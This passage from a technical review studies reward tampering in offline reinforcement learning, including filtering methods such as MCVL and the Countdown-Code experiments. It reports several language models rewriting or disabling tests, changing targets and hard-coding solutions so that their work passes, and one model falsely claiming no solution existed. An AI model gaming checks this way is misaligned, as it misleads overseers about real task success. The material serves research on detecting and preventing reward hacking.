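|---|---|---|---|---|
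| Imitation | 0.4% | 13.4% | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| IQL | 31.2% | 46.0% | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| CQL | 42.3% | 66.8% | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| MSG | 61.5% | 69.9% | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| EDAC | 68.5% | 71.2% | 15.2 | 39.6 |
| Robust IQL | 17.0% | 22.0% | 70.5 | 65.0 |

Robust IQL is the paper's own method. With random rewards, IQL and CQL scored almost the same. IQL's losses were clearly smaller than CQL's, but much of that difference comes from corrupted states, actions and next states. Corrupt rewards didn't affect imitation, which ignores rewards, but its scores were low to begin with.

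The ablations support the view that weighted imitation makes IQL resilient. In tests with all four elements corrupted, Yang and colleagues replaced IQL's last step with a policy that simply maximised Q, and performance dropped to nearly zero, far below plain imitation. Removing the expectile reduced performance less.

### Why random noise is a poor stand-in for tampering

Random corruption affects good and bad actions alike. The random numbers between −30 and 30 average zero, so replacing 30 per cent of the rewards with them reduces each action's expected logged reward to 0.7 times its true reward. Reversing the sign of 30 per cent reduces it to 0.4 times (0.7 − 0.3). Both kinds of corruption add noise, but the best policy by expected logged reward is still the best policy by true reward.

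In the earlier state with two honest actions, one is worth 0.9 and has 2,000 records, and the other is worth 0.6 and has 8,000. After the random corruption, their expected averages are 0.63 and 0.42, with typical errors of 0.21 and 0.11. A learner that picks the higher average still chooses the better action about four times in five, and almost always if the log is 100 times larger.

As with the short-circuited shower sensor, errors from tampering all raise the reward and all belong to one action, so more data doesn't average them out. Corruption affecting 30 per cent of all transitions may therefore do less harm than tampering in 1 per cent of them.

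Yang and colleagues ran a harsher test that came closer to changing the ranking. They multiplied 30 per cent of the rewards by −2, which leaves only 0.1 times the true reward on average. The ranking would reverse once the corrupted share passed a third. IQL scored 22.9 on walker2d and 24.7 on hopper, compared with 73.5 and 57.3 when the signs were simply reversed. The corruption still didn't favour any particular action.

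Noise can still lower scores sharply where true rewards are rare. In the maze tasks, the four-legged robot receives a reward only at the goal. With random rewards in 20 per cent of the transitions, IQL scored 12.4 on one medium-sized maze and about 1 on two large ones. When the same share of actions was corrupt instead, it scored 63.5 on the medium-sized maze. This fits IQL's tendency to carry high values back to earlier states, since a single large false reward can draw the policy towards a place with no goal. Robust IQL did better, with scores from 20 to 61.

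Yang and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted data from 0 to 50 per cent on walker2d. EDAC and MSG were already highly sensitive to corrupt rewards at 10 per cent, while Robust IQL held up best. This experiment comes closest to varying the share of tampering, but it varies the share of random errors in the whole log.

### What Robust IQL changes

Robust IQL changes IQL in three ways. It rescales the states so that each measurement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which mainly helps the networks handle states with very large numbers. It also trains Q with a different loss and combines the estimates of several Q-networks cautiously.

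The new loss is the *Huber loss*, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones:

$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x|\le\delta\\[6pt] |x|-\dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

With a squared loss, the best estimate for a set of rewards is their average, which a few huge values can shift a long way. The Huber loss makes the estimate behave more like a median. Yang and colleagues adopted it mainly because corrupted next states produced extreme targets for Q.

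The Huber loss could help when an action has both true and false records, as in the gridworld where the log doesn't show the switch. There, ten false rock records at +10 and about 20 true ones at −1 averaged 2.7, more than the 1 for a diamond. With δ = 1, the Huber estimate is −0.5. Under this loss, rocks look worse than diamonds until half of their records are false, compared with 18.2 per cent with the squared loss.

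But the Huber loss leaves the estimate at 1.0 or 100 in the 10,000-decision log, because all the tampering records there have the same reward and none is an outlier. It also undervalues real rewards that are large but uncertain. If an action truly gives 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 10, but the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is 0.11.

The third change trains three or five Q-networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates, close to the smallest. Random corruption made the networks disagree more about the corrupted records, so using a low quantile lowered the value of those records. Tampering that produces a consistent reward would not cause this disagreement.

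Yang and colleagues back up IQL's robustness with a theorem. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, it limits the true value that IQL loses by training on a corrupted log to

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

N is the number of records and R_max is the largest true reward. M, which is at least 1, measures coverage and grows if the policy that IQL imitates takes actions that are rare in the log. The total corruption ζ is the sum of the errors in all the records, where a reward that is off by 1 counts as 2. If ζ grows more slowly than N, the loss shrinks to zero as the log grows. But if agents tamper at a constant rate, ζ grows as fast as N and the limit does not shrink.

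The limit is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so a limit above 100 rules nothing out. The formula gives 20,000 × √(Mζ/N), which is below 100 only if Mζ/N is less than 0.000025. Even with M at 1, that means fewer than one reward in 80,000 can be off by 1. If 30 per cent of the rewards were off by 1, the limit would be about 15,000. IQL's good scores in the experiments therefore don't follow from the theorem.

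### Errors concentrated on one action

Zhang and colleagues' lower bound shows how much worse corruption is when it is concentrated. For a task with H steps and d state-action pairs, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below some constant times Hdε, where ε is again the fraction of the log that an adversary may change. This holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner chose beforehand how to collect the data.

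In the proof, the adversary again uses its whole budget on the least-logged pair, which can raise that pair's average reward by dε. Suppose the true reward of another action is dε/2 higher than that of the rare one. The learner can't determine from the data which action is better, so whichever it chooses, it may lose dε/2 per step. In the earlier example, with 1,000 pairs and an ε of 0.1 per cent, that loss is half the largest possible reward.

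The bound describes a worst case, since someone deliberately poisoning a log would choose an attack like this. Tampering resembles that attack. Tampering agents don't search for the pair with the fewest records, but they all record false rewards for the same action, which is rare because most agents work honestly.

When the data cover every action well, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need pessimism. It also doesn't need to know ε, as it must when coverage is poor. But its guarantee is meaningful only if ε is smaller than the coverage of the least-covered action (or, in the general version, of the least-covered direction in a set of features). This condition always fails when every record of tampering is false, because ε is then at least as large as the coverage of tampering. If 1 per cent of the decisions in the 10,000-decision log are tampering, for example, both are 1 per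 cent.

### A test with logged tampering

No published experiment appears to vary the share of tampering in the data for BCQ, CQL or IQL and measure the intended reward. The closest experiments are by Hong and colleagues, who used only genuine rewards, and by Opryshko and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues, who used online reinforcement learning.

Such an experiment would take far less computing than the runs by Li and colleagues. Apart from those with the Decision Transformer, their runs took about 83,000 hours in total, or roughly 5.5 hours each. At that rate, testing three learners, six tampering shares and two sizes of false reward, with ten repetitions, would take 360 runs, or about 2,000 hours. The designer would have to vary the share of tampering within the states where tampering is possible, and choose each learner's settings without looking at the intended reward.

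A share of 1 per cent would separate the methods well. By the earlier calculations, discrete BCQ should never tamper. But as the false reward rises from 1.0 to 100, the log-sum-exp version of CQL with α = 1 and IQL with τ = 0.9 and β = 3 should both go from tampering rarely or never to tampering practically every time. Any of these predictions could fail if a deep network does not clearly distinguish tampering from honest work.

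## Removing tampering records before the learner sees them

A designer who can recognise tampering records can delete them before training. Tampering then falls outside the support of the data, so pessimism keeps the policy away from it.

Deleting the tampering records would not be enough on its own. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that, without pessimism, an offline learner drifts towards actions that are missing from its data and have falsely high predicted rewards. Once the records are deleted, tampering could be one of those actions.

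Li and colleagues use their theorem on the survival instinct to derive a guarantee for combining pessimism with the removal of unsafe records. If the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay inside the log's support, a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will very probably visit only safe states. The logged agents need not have been safe, because a designer can delete their unsafe records afterwards. But deletion can leave a state with no records, and a policy that reaches such a state has to leave the support.

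### Deleting unsafe transitions in SafetyGymnasium

Li and colleagues tested the combination on 16 logs of SafetyGymnasium tasks, in which a simulated robot receives rewards for its work and costs for unsafe behaviour. The logs come from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and contain both safe and unsafe episodes. Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ordinary ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with three random seeds per setting.

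The table compares them with the best specialised algorithm for each task. Those algorithms used the full log, including its costs, and many also received a limit on total cost. A cost of 1 in the table means a total of 34.29 per episode, the harmonic mean of the benchmark's three limits (20, 40 and 80). An agent counts as safe if its cost in the table is 1 or below.

| Task | ATAC, reward | ATAC, cost | PSPI, reward | PSPI, cost | Specialised, reward | Specialised, cost |
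|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| PointButton2 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 1.51 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.40 | 2.79 | 0.34 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.61 | 4.45 | 0.55 | 2.84 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.55 | 2.30 | 0.45 | 2.55 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| PointPush1 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
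| PointPush2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| CarButton1 | −0.06 | 1.25 | −0.08 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 1.60 |
| CarButton2 | −0.11 | 1.22 | −0.08 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 1.58 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.66 | 5.51 | 0.64 | 5.92 | 0.60 | 1.73 |
| CarCircle2 | 0.64 | 5.96 | 0.64 | 5.99 | 0.66 | 2.53 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| CarPush1 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
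| CarPush2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.07 |

ATAC was safe on nine tasks and PSPI on six, compared with seven for the specialised algorithms. That is a good result for such a simple filter, although ATAC and PSPI often earned less reward.

Both learners failed badly on the circle tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes similar tasks, in which the robot earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. On CarCircle2, ATAC's total cost was about 204 per episode, and an episode lasts 500 steps according to *GAS* (2026). Li and colleagues suspect that these logs are hard to learn from, since the specialised algorithms struggled too. But ATAC and PSPI had more than twice the specialised algorithms' cost on all four circle tasks, so deletion may be partly responsible.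 Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain that conventional methods use plentiful unsafe samples to learn where the safe region ends. Deletion removes these samples, so a network could extend the circular movement past the boundary, and the log has no records of how to get back.

The conditions were favourable for filtering because every unsafe transition in these logs is labelled. Tampering records have no such labels, so in practice a filter would miss some of them.

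### When the filter misses a few records

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 decisions are tampering, each recorded with a false reward of 1.0, and a filter removes 95 of them without deleting any honest work. The count-based rule with b = 1 chooses tampering only if at least six of these records remain, so with five left the policy works honestly. If the filter removes only 94, six remain and the policy tampers every time.

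In practice, the number of tampering records the filter misses would vary. If it catches each record independently with a probability of 95 per cent, there is a 62 per cent chance that five or fewer remain, which is few enough for the count-based rule. Plain Q-learning works only if none remain, and the chance of that is 0.6 per cent. If the filter's catch rate is 98 per cent, the chances rise to 98 per cent for the count-based rule and 13 per cent for plain Q-learning.

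With a false reward of 100, a single remaining record defeats the count-based rule too. A larger log also requires a better filter. In a log of a million decisions with 10,000 tampering records, the rule still fails if more than six of them remain, so the filter would have to catch 99.94 per cent.

Filtering helps more with methods that depend on the proportion of tampering records in the log. Catching 95 per cent of the tampering records divides the odds of tampering in the log by 20. The table shows how often each learned policy tampers before and after the filter reduces 100 tampering records to five.

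| Method | Reward 1.0, before | Reward 1.0, after | Reward 100, before | Reward 100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based, b = 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BCQ, ten candidates | 9.6% | 0.5% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 35.5% | 2.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CQL with log-sum-exp, α = 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| IQL, τ = 0.9, β = 3, cap 100 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 16.3% |

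The CQL row assumes a policy that always takes the highest-valued action. BCQ with a threshold avoids tampering without the filter when the share of tampering records is 1 per cent, but the filter raises the share it can withstand from 23.1 to 85.7 per cent.

A designer could also keep the flagged records and change their rewards to 0. If 95 of the 100 are corrected, the average reward for tampering is 0.05, far below the average for honest work. With b = 1, the count-based rule avoids tampering if the filter catches at least 32 records, compared with 95 under deletion. Changing the rewards works only when the false rewards are modest, because a single missed reward of 100 still gives tampering an average of 1.0.

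When tampering persists, the effect of filtering depends on whether the filter's misses fall in the same episode. In the gridworld log where ten agents pressed the switch, each step after the press has ten false rewards for rocks. If the filter catches each one independently with 95 per cent probability, there is a 60 per cent chance that no record is left at a given step. A learner that stores each state separately, and gives states without records a value of zero, would then value pressing at about 7 on average, compared with 91 for collecting diamonds. But if the filter misses one whole episode, the full route stays in the data, and the count-based rule with b = 3 values it at 627. Even if the route has missing steps, a neural network might fill them in by treating neighbouring steps alike.

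### Predicting the effect of each transition

High reward is a poor sign of tampering, because legitimate improvements also earn high reward. A filter that keeps only work that passed its tests would keep successful tampering too. Opryshko and colleagues judge a transition by how learning from it would change the policy. Their method, *Modification-Considering Value Learning* (MCVL), works with online learners that keep a *replay buffer*, a growing store of past transitions to train on.

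MCVL first trains a reward model and a Q-network on seed data that contains no tampering. It then handles each new transition as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, MCVL adds the transition to the buffer without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it copies the agent's networks twice. It trains one copy on the buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new transition, for the same number of steps.
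3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them.
4. If the policy trained with the transition scores at least as high as the other, MCVL adds the transition to the buffer. Otherwise it discards the transition and resets the environment.

The score of a run of n steps is

$$m_0+\gamma m_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}m_{n-1}+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

Here m_t is the reward model's prediction for step t, counting from 0. The Q-network estimates the value of everything after those n steps. Both networks stay frozen during the comparison, so the false reward in the new transition can change what a policy does but can't raise the policy's score.

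In Box Moving, for example, the seed data comes from a version without the cell that gives a false +5. When the agent first triggers that cell in the full version, the copy trained on the transition learns to keep moving the box down. The frozen estimator scores this policy lower than one that moves the box up, so MCVL rejects the transition.

If every score is within ε of the policy's true return, measured by intended reward, the difference between the two scores is wrong by at most 2ε. MCVL is therefore guaranteed to reject any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and to accept any that would raise it by more than 2ε.

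With exact dynamics and enough runs, the error is at most

$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\epsilon_Q$$

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the Q-network. The gridworld experiments used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which gives 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. If the reward model is off by up to 0.05 and Q by up to 1, then ε is about 1, and an accepted transition could cost up to 2 points of a return that can't exceed 20. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real gap to be smaller, because the two scores share most of their errors. However, the guarantee covers one transition at a time, so small losses from many accepted transitions could add up.

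### Seven tasks with false rewards

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, and the robot arm with a hidden button appeared earlier. In Absent Supervisor, the designers always want the agent to avoid a certain cell on the shortest path, but the agent is punished for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. Tomato Watering is like the tomato world described earlier, but with a bucket instead of the sprinkler. Of the other two robots, a four-legged one gets a false bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving fast, and a running one gets a false bonus when its front end is low at high speed.

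They compared MCVL with the learners it was built on, DDQN (a standard form of deep Q-learning) in the gridworlds and TD3 on the robots. They also trained an *oracle*, the same learner with access to the intended reward. DDQN and TD3 exploited the false rewards, while MCVL ended up performing about as well as the oracle on the intended reward in all seven tasks. On the robots, MCVL did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the seed data, so it wasn't merely preserving a safe starting policy.

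In a version of Box Moving where collecting the unexpected +5 doesn't interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepted every transition and learned the best policy. A simpler filter that discarded all transitions with unexpected rewards lost useful ones and never reached the best performance in the standard version.

Other variants show how much the forecast matters. Comparing the policy before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent tampering, because the policy changes only once the Q-network gives tampering a higher value, and by then the estimator also rates tampering higher. Replacing rejected rewards with large penalties also worked less well than deleting the transitions. The penalties stopped the forecast copies from learning to tamper, which made the comparison less informative. This problem doesn't arise when rewards are corrected in a fixed log without forecasts.

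The comparison with a frozen reward model is the most useful one for offline learning. Here the learner ignored the observed rewards after the seed phase, used the reward model's predictions instead, and kept every transition. This matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs ended below the oracle's worst run, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. With the four-legged robot, one run exploited errors in the reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. (In Tomato Watering the frozen model also did badly, but MCVL had the help of a more accurate model of the world there.)

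### Seed data, world models and cost

MCVL can't distinguish tampering from progress without clean seed data. In Box Moving, it did no better than DDQN when it had no seed training. After 300 training steps on seed data, every run avoided tampering, even though most hadn't yet learned the best policy for the safe version.

The seed data must also give the reward model some basis for scoring tampering. In the 10,000-decision log, a model trained only on honest work might predict 0.6 for both actions. The two forecast policies would then tie, and MCVL accepts ties. MCVL also has no basis for rejecting unwanted behaviour that the model already rewards, as with the boat that circled a lagoon.

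Detection weakened when the seed data differed from the real task. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten in Absent Supervisor, a purely visual change, made MCVL less consistent, as did removing two walls.

In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only when it ran the forecast policies in a *non-delusional* transition model, which tracks which tomatoes are really watered even when the agent sees them all as watered. So for input tampering, the designer must already have a source of information that the tampering doesn't affect.

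The extra computation is considerable. Training the robot arm took 135 minutes instead of 75, the four-legged robot 206 instead of 68, and the running robot 272 instead of 65, even though the check was skipped when rewards matched the prediction.

### What a fixed log would require

All of these experiments used a replay buffer that grew as the agent acted. To apply MCVL to a fixed log, a designer would have to start from a part of the log known to be clean, or from separate seed data, and then screen the other records one by one. For language models, *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests that clean seed data could come from a small number of environments that are hard to exploit. It warns that a model trained on another model's clean-looking outputs might still pick up a tendency to exploit rewards, particularly if both started from the same base model.

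Scoring is harder offline because most of the experiments scored forecast policies by running them in the true environment. With only a fixed log, the learner would need a transition model learned from data. Opryshko and colleagues tried such a model in Box Moving, where a small network trained on 50 random episodes was accurate enough. In a larger task, the model would probably be least accurate for rare actions, including tampering.

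Screening could also require too much computation. With the default gridworld settings, each check takes 10,000 training steps. If 1 per cent of a million logged rewards conflicted with the reward model, checking them would take 100 million steps, a hundred times what Li and colleagues used to train one agent. The designer could avoid some of this training by reusing the forecast made without the new record until the accepted data changes.

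When MCVL runs online, it resets the environment after rejecting a transition, which ends the episode. In early trials without the reset, it sometimes missed a second tampering transition in the same episode, because the buffer no longer connected that transition to the start of the episode. A fixed log already contains the rest of the episode, so the safest choice is probably to delete everything in that episode after the first rejected record.

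Forecasts on a fixed log would also need a pessimistic learner to prevent extrapolation error, and the pessimism changes which records pass the screen. For example, suppose the learner uses the count-based rule with b = 1, and the reward model correctly gives tampering 0 and honest work 0.6. The first five tampering records with a reward of 1.0 don't change the policy, so the scores tie and all five pass. The sixth would make the policy tamper, so the screen rejects it and every later one. If the false reward is 100, the screen rejects even the first record. The final policy works honestly in both cases. In the first case, though, the log is only one record short of making the policy tamper, and retraining with a slightly smaller b could produce a policy that does.

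This filtering works only if the reward model stays fixed. MCVL normally keeps training the reward model on accepted transitions, and five accepted tampering records could lead it to assign tampering a reward of 1.0. The sixth tampering record would then raise the score, and all the rest would pass the filter.

Replacing every reward in the log with the frozen model's prediction and training a pessimistic learner on the result would take less work, because it needs no forecasts or simulated runs. The run with the four-legged robot may have failed because the policy sought out unlogged actions that the reward model overrated, and pessimism would also discourage this. But it would do little about logged tampering that the model overrates.

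## Language-model training data with rewritten tests

People who train language models to write code already screen their logs. They collect a stronger model's attempts, run the tests on each, and train a weaker model to imitate those that pass. This removes failures, but if the stronger model could edit the tests, some attempts may pass by tampering with them.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed tampering of this kind from a log, through imitation, into online reinforcement learning. It didn't use CQL, IQL or any other value-based offline method, but the experiment is unusually informative because the tampering in the log arose by accident and the researchers could measure it exactly.

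### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

In Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Countdown-Code puts the puzzle into two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains a function that checks the expression. The model returns both files in full, so it can change anything in either.

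The training reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution and 0 otherwise, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. The intended reward, which the model never receives in training, comes from a separate check of the expression against the original numbers and target. An answer that passes the returned test but fails the separate check must have changed a file. The model can tamper with the reward function by making the test always return True, or with its inputs by changing the numbers or the target.

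One trained model had to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It wrote that a search of simple combinations had found nothing, left the expression empty and rewrote the test to accept anything. The puzzle has a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10. Another model changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

This data can be compared with the 10,000-decision log if each puzzle is treated as a state and a whole answer as one action. If a model solves a puzzle in a fraction q of its honest attempts, honest work has a value of q and tampering has a value of 1, so the value gap is 1 − q. The gap is 0.4 at a success rate of 60 per cent, as in the first version of the example, and 1 on a puzzle that the model can't solve.

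### Why filtering by outcome keeps tampering

Khalifa and colleagues used o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to generate about 16,000 solution traces. The model sometimes edited the test when it couldn't find a solution, even though it wasn't prompted to cheat. As is common practice, they kept every trace that passed its own test, which left 15,599. About 1.2 per cent of these, or roughly 187, contained tampering.

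This kind of filter cannot remove successful tampering, because tampering succeeds by passing the test. It removes only honest failures and failed tampering, so the share of successful tampering in the log can only rise. The share hardly rose here because o4-mini rarely failed. But if a weaker teacher solved 10 per cent of its tasks honestly and tampered successfully in another 1.2 per cent, tampering would make up 10.7 per cent of the filtered log.

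The tampering share rises most on the puzzles where tampering happens. If the teacher can't solve a puzzle, the filter deletes all the teacher's honest attempts and keeps only the tampering. No method that compares logged actions within a state can then reject the tampering, because the data for that state contain nothing else.

Preference data could easily have the same problem. If a designer builds each training pair from an answer that passed the tests and one that failed, an answer that passed by tampering is always labeled the better of the two, even when the other was an honest attempt.

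Fine-tuning on filtered answers can greatly reduce a model's true accuracy even without a later online stage. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on sampled answers that pass an outcome check. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, true accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 48.4 per cent after training on clean prompts and 5.7 per cent after training on prompts with a loophole. The paper adds a second filter that looks for signs of hacking in a trace's gradients, the changes that training on the trace would make to the model. This filter still let through a fair number of suspect traces. Of the traces it kept, 88 per cent passed counterfactual tests, compared with 71 per cent for an earlier detector that measures how much reasoning an answer needed.

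### Imitation as the limit of staying close to the log

After filtering, Khalifa and colleagues trained weaker models to reproduce the remaining traces (supervised fine-tuning). This is the limiting case of staying close to the log, and a KL penalty with a very large λ or BCQ with a threshold of 1 would give much the same policy. It also resembles IQL's weighted imitation, with a weight of 1 for every trace that passed and 0 for every trace that failed. A passing trace that rewrote the tests therefore gets the same weight as one with a correct solution.

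A policy that imitates the log should therefore tamper at about the rate found in the log, and Khalifa and colleagues found rates near zero after this stage. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the stage with the same code and data on the open model Qwen3-8B and measured a tampering rate of 4.7 per cent, about four times the share in the log.

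The difference probably arises because the teacher tended to tamper when it was stuck. A weaker model gets stuck more often, and the outcome filter had removed the examples in which the teacher got stuck and failed without tampering. A model can therefore match the log's behavior in each situation and still have a higher overall rate of tampering than the log, because it is stuck more often.

### What online training did next

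Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models online on 4,000 new puzzles with the test-based reward, using *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to each puzzle, and GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

Eight models that hadn't imitated the log went through this stage first. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have tampered throughout.

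Those six models then imitated the 15,599 traces and went through the same online training. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, peaked at tampering rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training and exceeded 96 per cent in the final evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered in 96.3 per cent of answers when it always chose the most likely next token, but in 85.0 per cent with ordinary random sampling.

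Other models tampered less often. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero throughout, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that size, architecture and earlier training all matter, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

Imitation could have changed the models in ways unrelated to the tampering traces, so the most useful control is the same log without them. Khalifa and colleagues deleted every tampering trace, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and ran identical online training. Tampering stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. Roughly 187 tampering traces among 15,599 were therefore enough to make a model that could solve most of its puzzles honestly rewrite the test almost every time.

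The log also influenced how the models tampered. Nearly every tampering answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper from online training alone, always changed the target and left the test as it was.

Some of this carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues counted solutions that hard-coded the visible tests or returned a constant. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of such solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 3 per cent in the original model to 38 per cent after both stages. On harder LeetCode problems, the share rose less, to 14 per cent. Another language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

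### The share of tampering and the number of records

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of tampering in the imitation data, using three small models. Each training set held 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were tampering. (The largest share needs 400 tampering examples, about twice as many as the original log contained, so they must have repeated some or generated more.)

| Model | Final tampering rate, 5% share | Final tampering rate, 10% and 20% shares |
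|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

A higher share of tampering examples made tampering start earlier in all three models and raised its final rate in two of them. The difference was most striking in Llama-3.2-3B, whose tampering rate stayed below 20 per cent with about 187 tampering examples among 15,599 but reached about 80 per cent with only 100 among 2,000. The share seems to have mattered more than the number, although the smaller set also contained far fewer honest examples. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with the finding of Souly and colleagues (2025) that a near-constant number of poisoned samples was enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the dataset.

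The Qwen2.5-3B result is hard to interpret because the comparison has no arm without tampering. The instruction-tuned version of this model reached a tampering rate of about 60 per cent from online training alone, but levelled off at 19 per cent when 5 per cent of its imitation data contained tampering. Perhaps it learned to solve the puzzles from the 1,900 honest examples and so had less to gain from tampering. If so, the honest part of a log can protect a model even when the rest is contaminated.

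### How rare tampering takes over

Online training can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If each step covers 32 puzzles with eight answers each, the model writes 25,600 answers in its first 100 steps. A model that tampers once in a million answers will almost certainly not tamper in that time, so GRPO will have no tampering to reinforce. A model that tampers in 0.1 per cent of answers, which would still look close to zero in most evaluations, will tamper about 26 times, and nearly every attempt will earn the full reward. Imitation keeps tampering rare but still makes it frequent enough for online training to reinforce.

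GRPO then gives the most credit to tampering on hard puzzles. If one answer in a group of eight tampers and the seven honest ones fail, the tampering answer gets a standardised score of 2.65. On an easy puzzle where seven answers succeed and one fails, each correct answer gets 0.38, about a seventh as much.

The reward alone doesn't account for a rate of 96 per cent, however. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that at the exact optimum of reward minus a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. Suppose a model starts with 50 per cent correct answers, 1 per cent tampering and 49 per cent failures on every puzzle. Tampering at the optimum then can't exceed 1/51, or about 2 per cent, however small the penalty is. It could be much more common on puzzles that the model almost never solves, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered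 on almost all puzzles, including ones it could presumably have learned to solve.

They attribute such a departure to the policy using the same parameters for every puzzle. When rewriting the test earns a reward on one puzzle, the update also makes rewriting more likely on the others. Rewriting works on all of them, so no update makes it less likely. A correct expression is specific to its puzzle, so rewarding one does less to make correct expressions likely on other puzzles.

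Li, Pandey and Chen tested this with 64 multiplication problems and a language model of about 100,000 parameters. Each problem accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In one version the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in another it was the same for all 64. At the start, wrong answers had about 13 per cent of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. Under GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when the wrong answers were all different and rose by 66 when they were the same. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the result no longer depended on whether the wrong answers were the same.

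This fits Countdown-Code well, but Li, Pandey and Chen offer the connection only as a hypothesis and haven't tested it on larger models. With one standard optimiser, the learning rate determined whether the shared wrong answer spread or stayed near its starting level. Their result is therefore weaker evidence for any particular rate of growth than for the claim that a universal loophole is more dangerous than a local one.

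Models can also learn to tamper without imitating examples of it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct online on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with permission to rewrite the tests and no imitation stage. Both models rewrote tests from the first step, but their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. They went back to honest attempts, earned little reward, and then returned to rewriting, replacing the tests with print statements that can't fail. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama still did. Limiting how many correct answers counted towards each update made both models tamper sooner.

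Llama-3.2-3B had resisted tampering in Countdown-Code when it was not first trained to imitate the log, so resistance seems to depend on the task as well as the model. The value gap is a plausible reason. A model that solves few problems gains more reward by tampering, and online training then needs less prior imitation of the log to produce it.

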